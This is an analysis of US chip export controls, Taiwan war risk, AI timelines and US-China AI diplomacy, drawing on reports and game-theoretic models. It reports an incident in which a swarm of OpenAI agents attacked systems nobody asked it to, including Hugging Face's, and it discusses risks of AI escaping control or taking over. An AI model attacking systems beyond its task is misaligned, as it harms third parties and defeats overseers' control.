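Kavanagh expects that a war between the US and China over Taiwan would kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side and risk nuclear escalation. She says it could cost tens of trillions of dollars. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated a lower cost of about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output. The Lowy Institute article compares that figure with the much smaller costs of the war in Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic. Much of the loss in Bloomberg's model comes from factories around the world that can't finish their products without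 Taiwanese chips.

Bloomberg's figures for each country are more useful for judging the silicon shield. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cut output in the first year by almost 17% in China, nearly 7% in the US and 40% in Taiwan. A blockade would cut output by about 9% in China and 3% in the US. China would lose more than the US in both cases, mainly because it would lose trade with the US and US allies. At least over the whole economy, this is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument for disabling the factories.

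China might accept a larger economic loss than the US would suffer in return for a relative gain in AI. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost China about a sixth of its annual output, so its leaders would have to value that gain at more than this, on top of the military losses. That could seem reasonable to them only if they firmly believed AI would be decisive. The estimate predates most of the boom in data centres, so it probably understates how much a war would cost the US now.

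Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions and wider financial effects. The two firms' figures measure different things, and neither is a reliable prediction, because no such war has been fought. But by both estimates, even a conflict short of invasion would be extremely expensive.

### Intelligence assessments, surveys and war games

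In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies concluded that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed date for unification (Ma and Hiciano, *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027*). They judged that Chinese officials consider an invasion extremely difficult and likely to fail, especially if the US intervened. In the agencies' view, China's decision would depend on factors such as the readiness of its forces, Taiwan's politics and whether the US would fight. The agencies mentioned semiconductors as something a war would disrupt, but did not name chips or AI as a reason for China to start one.

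Some China specialists told The Washington Times (2026) that the agencies were wrong about 2027. Analysts cited by KEYT, an American news station, didn't expect the assessment to change military preparations on any side. The German Marshall Fund agrees with the agencies that Beijing would rather coerce Taiwan than fight, and calls an invasion or blockade "neither imminent nor inevitable".

Surveys of experts show more concern, though about longer periods. In the Atlantic Council's survey of strategists and foresight specialists, published in early 2025, 65% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. The rise came as interest in AGI grew in Washington, but also after large Chinese military exercises and Trump's re-election. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, so the result can't show whether AI played any part.

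In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, about nine in ten of the American experts thought that China could carry out a quarantine effectively, but only about a quarter thought it could invade effectively. The Taiwanese experts were more doubtful about both. The most plausible forms of pressure would therefore leave the factories standing, at least for a while.

War games mostly treat chips as something a war would destroy. In a game that CSIS ran 24 times for a 2023 report, China invaded Taiwan in 2026. The invasion failed in most runs, but the US typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In 26 blockade games that CSIS reported in 2025, electricity shortages could shut down manufacturing, including chip production. Both sets of games began after China had decided to act, so they can show how a war might go but not whether AI would make China more likely to start one. Testing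 that would require games in which players representing China held different beliefs about AI and could choose not to attack.

### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

Taiwan was Xi's main subject when he met Trump in Beijing in May. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Chinese state media reported during the talks that Xi had called "the Taiwan question" the most important issue between the two countries and warned of conflict if it was mishandled. The warning followed China's usual position that the danger comes from support for Taiwan's independence.

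When Xi and Trump met again in Washington in September, they spoke publicly about AI. Xi said AI should always remain under human control, while Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) listed Taiwan separately, among the long-standing disputes between the two countries.

Ma and Hiciano note that Trump has also said China won't invade Taiwan while he is in office. If Beijing intends to wait until at least January 2029, it either doesn't expect AI to settle the contest before then or doesn't think a war would change the result. But this is Trump's account of Beijing's intentions, and Beijing would have good reason to encourage it if it were planning an attack.

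## Whether the costs are worth bearing only if advanced AI is near

Chip controls have downsides for the US every year, whether or not AI ever becomes decisive. China has responded to some of them by restricting mineral exports, American companies lose sales, and the controls may add somewhat to the risk of war. But people who see AI as a decisive race expect the main benefit only when somebody builds an AI powerful enough to settle it. Some critics conclude that the controls make sense only if that will happen soon.

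The argument has four premises:

1. The costs recur for as long as the policy lasts.
2. The main benefit is that the US will be ahead when decisive AI arrives.
3. The American lead will shrink, because China is learning to make its own chips and the controls give it more reason to.
4. Any other benefits are too small to cover the costs.

If all four premises are true, the controls are worthwhile only if decisive AI is likely to arrive before the lead runs out. Otherwise the US spends years protecting an advantage that will be gone by the time it would matter. People who make this argument rarely state the fourth premise, which may be the weakest.

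### Who makes the argument

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks the export restrictions will lead to a Chinese victory in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics that quotes Patel, recommends no policy but treats AI timelines as the most important factor in choosing one. If transformative AI is two or three years away, denying China chips could limit how much AI it can run. If it is ten or more years away, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then.

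The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar point in January 2025 about a Biden administration plan to ration AI chips worldwide. *America's plan to control global AI*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes the plan as five bets, one of them on AGI. If AGI did not arrive by about 2027, any American advantage would probably be "less important and less enduring". If it did, the US could make many mistakes in enforcing the controls and still stay ahead for long enough.

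Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) supported selling the H200 to China because it judged that AI progress had hit a wall. That judgment was wrong, as progress has since sped up. By the article's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger than it was in February.

These writers mostly count lost sales and faster Chinese self-reliance as the harms. ICLE adds a greater risk of war over Taiwan, but they hardly mention Chinese retaliation through mineral restrictions. Including that retaliation strengthens the argument, though perhaps not by much. The US Geological Survey estimated that a year without any Chinese gallium or germanium would reduce output by $3.4 billion. According to the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2025), Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the 2025 restrictions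 on chips like the H20. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that lost chip sales matter at least as much as lost gallium and germanium supplies. The rare-earth licensing that stopped car factories probably cost more than either, but China introduced it in response to tariffs.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls cost the US 1 unit a year for five years, and that the lead they provide is worth 20 units if decisive AI arrives in that time. With a 50% chance of arrival, the expected gain is 0.5 × 20 = 10, twice the total cost of 5. With a 10% chance, the expected gain is only 2, which is 3 less than the cost. The controls break even at a 25% chance.

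The 20 must represent only the difference the controls make, not the whole value of being ahead, because American companies already led in AI before October 2022 and might still lead without controls.

The example also assumes that China couldn't quickly copy what the US had built. In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that policy should depend on three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

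Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy and China is racing. They find the case for chip controls weaker if superintelligence is achievable but easy to copy. Controls could still delay China if it copied by stealing or distilling models, but they would be nearly useless if China had built good chips of its own. In the invented example, a 50% chance that China would copy the breakthrough in time would cut the gain on the short timeline from 10 to 5, so the policy would only break even.

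Timelines can also be too short for a new control to help. A Chinese company might need six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and another six to eighteen to develop a model on them. A ban on chip sales can therefore take a year or two to affect what Chinese AI can do, and a ban on chipmaking machines takes longer. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chip policy comes too late if timelines are short and matters little if they are long, partly because data centres will go wherever the highest-paying customers want them.

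The argument about timelines leaves out the period when a control has had time to work but China hasn't yet caught up in chipmaking. It also leaves out the controls already in force. The 2022 controls have had four years to take effect, and the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad could work faster than a ban on sales, because a customer who loses a rental contract loses the compute at once. It would be more accurate to say that controls help most when decisive AI is more than a few months but less than several decades away.

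### If believing in imminent AI adds danger

The costs discussed so far are the same whether advanced AI is near or distant. But the risk of war may grow with the belief that decisive AI is near, because the assumptions that make a race urgent for one government also give its rival a reason to attack (the "Manhattan Trap"). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that such a belief could lead Beijing to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development.

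Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Feldman give Beijing some grounds for this fear. They write that if the US narrowly reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to try to stop others from reaching it too.

Suppose the harm from this added danger is 15 times the chance of arrival. At 50% it adds 7.5, raising the total harm to 12.5 against a gain of 10. At 10% it adds 1.5, raising the total to 6.5 against a gain of 2. The policy now fails even on the short timeline, and it would fail at any chance below 100%, because the added harm grows almost as fast as the expected gain.

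However, the harm from the controls depends on how likely governments think it is that advanced AI is near, while the benefit depends on how likely it actually is. The controls therefore do worst when governments overestimate that chance. If both governments thought it was 50% and it was really 10%, the harm would be 12.5 and the benefit 2. If they thought it was 10% and it was really 50%, the harm would be 6.5 and the benefit 10. Exaggerated talk of imminent AGI could make the controls a worse policy even if nothing about the chips changed.

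The result also depends on how much of the danger the export controls cause. Even without them, American companies would keep building AI, and Beijing would still have reason to fear the result. If the controls caused only a third of the added danger, their total cost would be 7.5 on the short timeline and 5.5 on the long one. They would then be worthwhile only on the short timeline, as the original argument claims. The danger is therefore a stronger argument against racing in general than against export controls.

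### If the controls help without AGI

The fourth premise fails if the controls have enough value without decisive AI. Officials' stated aims for the October 2022 rule concerned China's military modernisation, weapons and surveillance, and don't depend on AGI. For example, a supercomputer can help design a missile, and AI much simpler than today's can recognise faces.

Suppose these ordinary benefits are worth 6 over the five years. The gain then rises to 16 on the short timeline and 8 on the long one, both above the cost of 5. The policy would be worthwhile even if decisive AI had no chance of arriving, because the ordinary benefits alone exceed the cost.

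| Assumptions | Gain and cost at a 50% chance | Gain and cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Belief adds danger | 10 and 12.5 | 2 and 6.5 |
| Controls bring ordinary benefits | 16 and 5 | 8 and 5 |
| Both | 16 and 12.5 | 8 and 6.5 |

With both changes, the policy is still worthwhile on either timeline, but only because the ordinary benefits (6) exceed the ordinary costs (5). If the ordinary benefits were 3, total benefits would barely exceed total costs at a 50% chance (13 to 12.5) and would fall short of them at 10% (5 to 6.5). The answer therefore depends at least as much on the size of the ordinary benefits as on timelines.

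Officials may have had motives other than those they stated. Brookings cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls mainly to a belief on the National Security Council that better chips would lead to better AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats the controls as a policy about advanced AI, with chips as the means. Brookings says the hope of reaching superintelligence first also shaped later rules, including the worldwide plan of January 2025, which the Trump administration repealed that May.

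But officials' motives for the chip controls don't determine what the controls achieve. Whether officials wrote a rule because they feared AGI or for purely military reasons, it may or may not keep chips out of a weapons laboratory.

Little public evidence exists on the size of the military benefit. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 paper for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that armed forces gain less from having the newest model than from putting a suitable one into service. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work, and it reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with one that was 20 months old. Graylin believes that Chinese agencies have far fewer such delays. If so, certification delays could erase the entire US lead of five to nine months.

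This is a good reason to doubt that a small lead in models gives much military advantage. It is a weaker objection to limiting China's compute, which determines how many copies of a model the country can run. Patel argues in the ICLE brief that training a model does "effectively nothing" by itself, and that the economic and military gains come from using it on a large scale.

ITIF and Graylin both oppose broad controls, but ITIF wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems, and Graylin would keep narrow controls against military threats. If narrow controls could deliver most of the ordinary benefit, only the remainder should count in favor of broad ones. But narrow controls are hard to enforce because an online shop and an army can use the same chips, and the seller can't easily tell who will be using them a year later.

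### Amodei's case for controls

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the newest argument for export controls, and it also calls for American companies to slow down. It gives two reasons for slowing. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

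He wants independent evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He doesn't want to stop AI development, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to make their systems safer.

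In a passage that Bauschard quotes and criticises, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei thinks those projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and could give China the means to dominate democracies militarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) therefore calls for both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

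He wants both because American models are about five to nine months ahead, less than the extra year or two he hopes for. To get that time, the US would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down as well. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, he imagined a two-year lead, of which the US might use six months for safety. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race.

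On this view, the lead is valuable because the US can give up some of it without falling behind. Amodei's argument still depends on timelines, since there is little reason to build that lead now if dangerous AI is decades away. A lead meant for safety could also still frighten Beijing, which can't easily distinguish it from one meant for domination. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out.

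Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays fit within the present lead, but a legal wait of 90 days, repeated for two generations of models, could use up six months, or nearly all of that lead.

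There are good reasons to think the US could slow down by more than Amodei allows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, Forethought) gives a different reason. Parrack thinks the main American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. He puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research can't be divided perfectly among more machines; the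 figures imply that speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. An American company could therefore use some of its compute to keep up with China's research and the rest to work on safety and security.

Compute also determines how much AI each country can use. Suppose China has 1 unit and uses half of it for research. If the US uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 of its 9 units left to run AI in the economy and the armed forces, 17 times what China has left. Parrack adds that a slower pace might make little difference anyway, because accidents and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

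If Parrack is right, Amodei's plan requires less tightening of controls than he suggests. But it still requires some controls, because the 9-to-1 ratio depends partly on them. That ratio would be less reassuring if China combined its companies' compute in a single project while American companies kept competing with one another.

Bauschard's sharper objection is that Amodei says AI might escape human control when he discusses accidents, but assumes it will obey the government that owns it when he discusses China. If a badly built AI would not obey its makers, a reckless Chinese project would endanger Beijing too, and would not reliably give China military dominance.

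Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When the first essay appeared, Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning the commercial AI race and preparing to go public. Limits on everyone's speed would tend to help the leading company, which is a reason to have an independent regulator set them, whatever Amodei's motives are.

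### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang favors nearly the opposite policy because he expects AI to develop differently. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies see recursive self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development. If so, a few more years of good chips won't give China a permanent advantage. The important question is then whose chips the world uses, and selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American hardware. Transformer reports that David Sacks would also rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

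ITIF adds that chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next generation of products because the American market alone is too small. Graylin reports that some Chinese developers have already begun to adapt their models to Chinese chips and have trained some models on those chips. Developers who got used to Chinese chips might not return to Nvidia even if Washington let them.

This case is stronger if advanced AI is far off, because a Chinese chip industry would have time to grow. There is less evidence that the controls have already created a serious rival. McGuire projected that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. Graylin, who thinks controls speed up Chinese innovation, still puts Chinese chipmaking one or two generations behind.

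Keeping China dependent on American chips also requires China's cooperation. Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy the H200 even after Washington allowed the sales. A government that wants self-reliance can buy American chips while it needs them and keep funding its own chip industry, which would give China more compute now.

Dependence gives Washington influence only if it is willing to cut off the supply. Doing so would amount to imposing the controls that Huang opposes, and China has shown that it can retaliate. Nvidia also profits from the sales, so its interest is at least as obvious as Anthropic's. Nanos and colleagues expect no return to the old policy, even though Huang is back in charge of the company.

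### How much the controls could change the lead

The table compares the two policies using Rhodium Group's projections of December 2026. It shows how much compute the US would have for each unit available to Chinese companies if Washington made deals on renting compute, and if it enforced strict controls.

| Policy | Chinese chip production | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | Weak | 7 | 5 |
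| Deals | Strong | 7 | 3 |
| Strict controls | Weak | 12 | 17 |
| Strict controls | Strong | 12 | 5 |

If Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy, strict controls make the lead larger in every case. In 2030 the lead is more than three times as large as it would be otherwise if production is weak, and about 1.7 times as large if production is strong. The benefit therefore lasts at least until the end of the decade, longer than critics of the controls tend to assume.

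Huang would say that Chinese production does depend on the policy, because controls push China to make more chips. If he is right, the relevant comparison is between strict controls with strong Chinese production and deals with weak Chinese production. The American lead in 2030 is 5 to 1 in both cases, but in 2027 it is larger under strict controls. Any advantage of selling would therefore have to come from revenue and influence, or appear after 2030.

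The scenarios don't show how much a larger lead in compute would help. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, widening the US lead from 7:1 to 12:1 by limiting China's supply would slow Chinese research by about a quarter. That would be a real advantage in a close contest, but hardly a decisive one. The limit on supply would have a larger effect on how much AI China could use.

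The figures also depend on enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks either policy would require ending smuggling and unregulated renting. Nanos and colleagues estimate from public trade statistics that at least $11 billion of servers, probably for AI, reached China through Southeast Asia in 2026. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the US and use it from abroad.

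Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely commit to neither scenario and end up somewhere between them. If advanced AI is far off, this may be the worst of the three outcomes. China would keep building its own industry because it couldn't rely on American supplies, while the US would gain neither the largest possible lead nor the full revenue from sales.

### How near advanced AI is

Some of the best evidence that advanced AI is near comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach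 up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach about 2,000 hours, or one working year, in slightly less than two years.

These are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the trend is not a forecast of AGI. A model could write excellent code and still be poor at managing people or judging which research to pursue. But software development is a large part of the work AI would need to do to build its own successors.

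The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. The milestone is demanding because a single difficult occupation could delay it for years. The panel answered before the acceleration that Amodei says began around the summer.

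The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a fairly long wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation, but put the chance at about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil's 20% probability matters more to the case for export controls than the 2040 date for full automation. In the original invented example, a 20% chance gives an expected gain of 4 against a cost of 5, just short of breaking even. But Erdil's figure covers only about the first two of the five years, so the probability over the whole period would be higher. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 can therefore still reasonably support the controls now.

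Someone can also expect AGI by 2030 and reasonably oppose these measures. The example requires AI that settles the contest between the two countries, which is much more than AI that does most office work. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within five years, but only a 20% chance of giving its owner a lasting advantage once it arrived, the chance of decisive AI would be 10%, the same as on the long timeline.

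## Whether race framing makes cooperation on AI risk harder

Some dangers of AI would hurt the United States and China alike, such as a system that escapes its makers' control or one that helps terrorists build a weapon. If these dangers are serious, the harms of the race include the loss of any safeguards that the two governments could have agreed on but didn't. Critics say race framing makes such agreements harder to reach. Many supporters of racing answer that little has been lost, because either side would break an agreement as soon as it could gain from it.

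### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

That answer treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Neither can trust the other's promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking its own. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

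Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because even the winner would face terrible risks. One is war, for the reasons given in "The Manhattan Trap". The winner could also lose control of its system. A technology that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm the state that built it, and the sudden jump that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

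Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with these payoffs to a state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*

or when *p* is above 1/9. The state needs to be only a little more than 11% sure of its rival's restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete certainty would not be enough.

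The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing while the rival holds back. A larger prize raises the confidence a state needs:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 11% |
| 6 | Above 20% |
| 8 | Above 33% |
| 9 | Above 50% |
| 10 or more | Even certainty is not enough |

Once the prize is above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Race framing makes the prize look larger to governments by implying that the winner will dominate the century. It also makes being left behind look worse. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same, a state must be 58% sure that its rival will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. At −100, it must be 93% sure. With these payoffs the game is still a trust dilemma, but it requires far more trust than two suspicious governments are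 likely to have.

Katzke and Futerman would reply that anyone who believes the prize is so large must also believe in the dangers that come with it, which reduce its value. The disagreement is therefore about how likely a state thinks it is to win safely. In one of their examples, a self-interested state races despite the danger. The US thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. It considers losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse that choice, even if both governments still put their own interests ahead of humanity's.

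### When a moratorium would suit both states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when two self-interested states would both stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, which harms both states equally. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is *C*, in the same units, so a *C* of 3 means a loss three times as large as the value of winning.

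If its rival pauses, a state should also pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^−*B*) × *L* − 1

Here *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B* is the boost that racing gives against a rival that has paused. *B* equals 0.15/*σ*, where *σ* stands for technological uncertainty. The more uncertain the technology, the less a burst of speed helps. If its rival races, a state should still pause when

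*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Joint pause becomes possible | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Higher uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

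If the loss that governments fear is below the lower threshold, both states race. If it is between the two thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma, and if it is above the higher one, both pause without needing to trust each other. Race framing raises *W*, and an increase in *W* from 0.7 to 1 doubles the loss that governments must fear before a joint pause is possible.

When one side is ahead, a pause is harder to arrange if the danger seems moderate but easier if it seems extreme. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and the other assumptions are those in the table's first row. The laggard will now agree to pause only if *C* is above 2.8, because it has less to lose by cutting corners. If *C* is above 4.3, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard will then prefer to pause too. With some larger leads, there is also a range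 of *C* in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing.

The model assumes that both governments see the same *C*, choose only once, and can't slow down without stopping. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications. They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries created after 2023. But the trend in Washington has been less steady. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

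Neither set of payoffs includes the money a country earns from AI before it reaches superintelligence. A 2026 RAND model that Roussel and colleagues cite does include these earnings, and its title describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country that pauses gives up those earnings for certain to avoid a danger that may never occur.

### How race talk could spoil an agreement

If leaders see AI as a race that one country must win, restraint looks like losing. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI alert system in September 2026, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the best direct evidence for critics of the race framing, because a president gave the race as his reason for avoiding limits. But his administration has also opposed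 AI regulation on other grounds, so he might have resisted guardrails anyway.

Offers of restraint can also look like tricks, since each side may suspect the other of proposing a pause to protect its lead or to catch up. Accusations make this suspicion worse. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several hostile American moves around the May summit, including a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. But China's distillation of American models would have caused resentment even without the race framing.

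Disputes over other issues can also halt talks. China suspended military and climate talks with the US in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over US weapons sales to Taiwan. The new AI dialogue faces the same risk because it grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September during trade consultations. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been the dialogue's main American advocate. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI talks might well stop too.

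Supporters of racing reply that rivals who fear the same thing can cooperate without trusting each other. Bessent adds that a lead gives the US leverage. In May he told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of American superiority (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In a fuller version of the interview, he doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (quoted in Awesome Capital, 2026, *Bessent*).

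The argument from fear is the stronger of the two. The US led in AI in both years, so its lead can't explain why talks stalled in 2025 and advanced in 2026. Fear fits the timing better. In May, Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By September, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced slowdowns, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). But fear of losing still limited the response, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allowed.

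### What the Cold War suggests

The US and the Soviet Union cooperated while calling each other mortal enemies. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. Three years later he signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They used it during the Middle East war of 1967 to explain their fleets' movements to each other. The hotline was easy to accept because it did not weaken either side's military, but it did nothing to slow the arms race. The two governments did not agree to limit their main nuclear weapons until 1972, and both kept adding warheads afterwards.

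Cold War evidence is mixed on whether leverage helps produce arms control agreements. In 1946, when only the US had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the US would have kept its bombs until the new system was working. The arms control agreements of 1972 came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But NATO began placing new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the US and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap that whole class of missile. Supporters of negotiating from strength often cite this case, although Mikhail Gorbachev had also become the Soviet leader in between.

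Race talk did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from cooperating during the Cold War. Their history gives some support to the view that rivals soon agree on ways to avoid accidents but take much longer to limit what they are competing over.

### The official talks since 2024

The American and Chinese governments have recorded five main steps on AI:

| Occasion | Outcome | What it obliges them to do |
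|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A day of talks without a joint statement | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep a political pledge, without inspections |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that their governments will discuss AI | Meet |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Meet again in November and set up the channel |
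| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", according to Trump | Nothing that either side has published |

The Geneva talks are some of the best evidence that chip controls hinder cooperation on AI risk. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. The two governments apparently didn't meet again specifically on AI for more than two years, though a change of president and a trade war may have caused the gap.

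Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting reported the pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. The pledge also didn't cover any other military use of AI.

The May 2026 summit restarted the process. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI out of the wrong hands. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry described the purpose more broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

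The September agreement was more concrete. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching texts from the White House and the Chinese State Council. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the State Council's text still refers to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides agreed to use the new name. The texts also differ on the date of the next session, which the White House promised "by November" and the State Council "in November".

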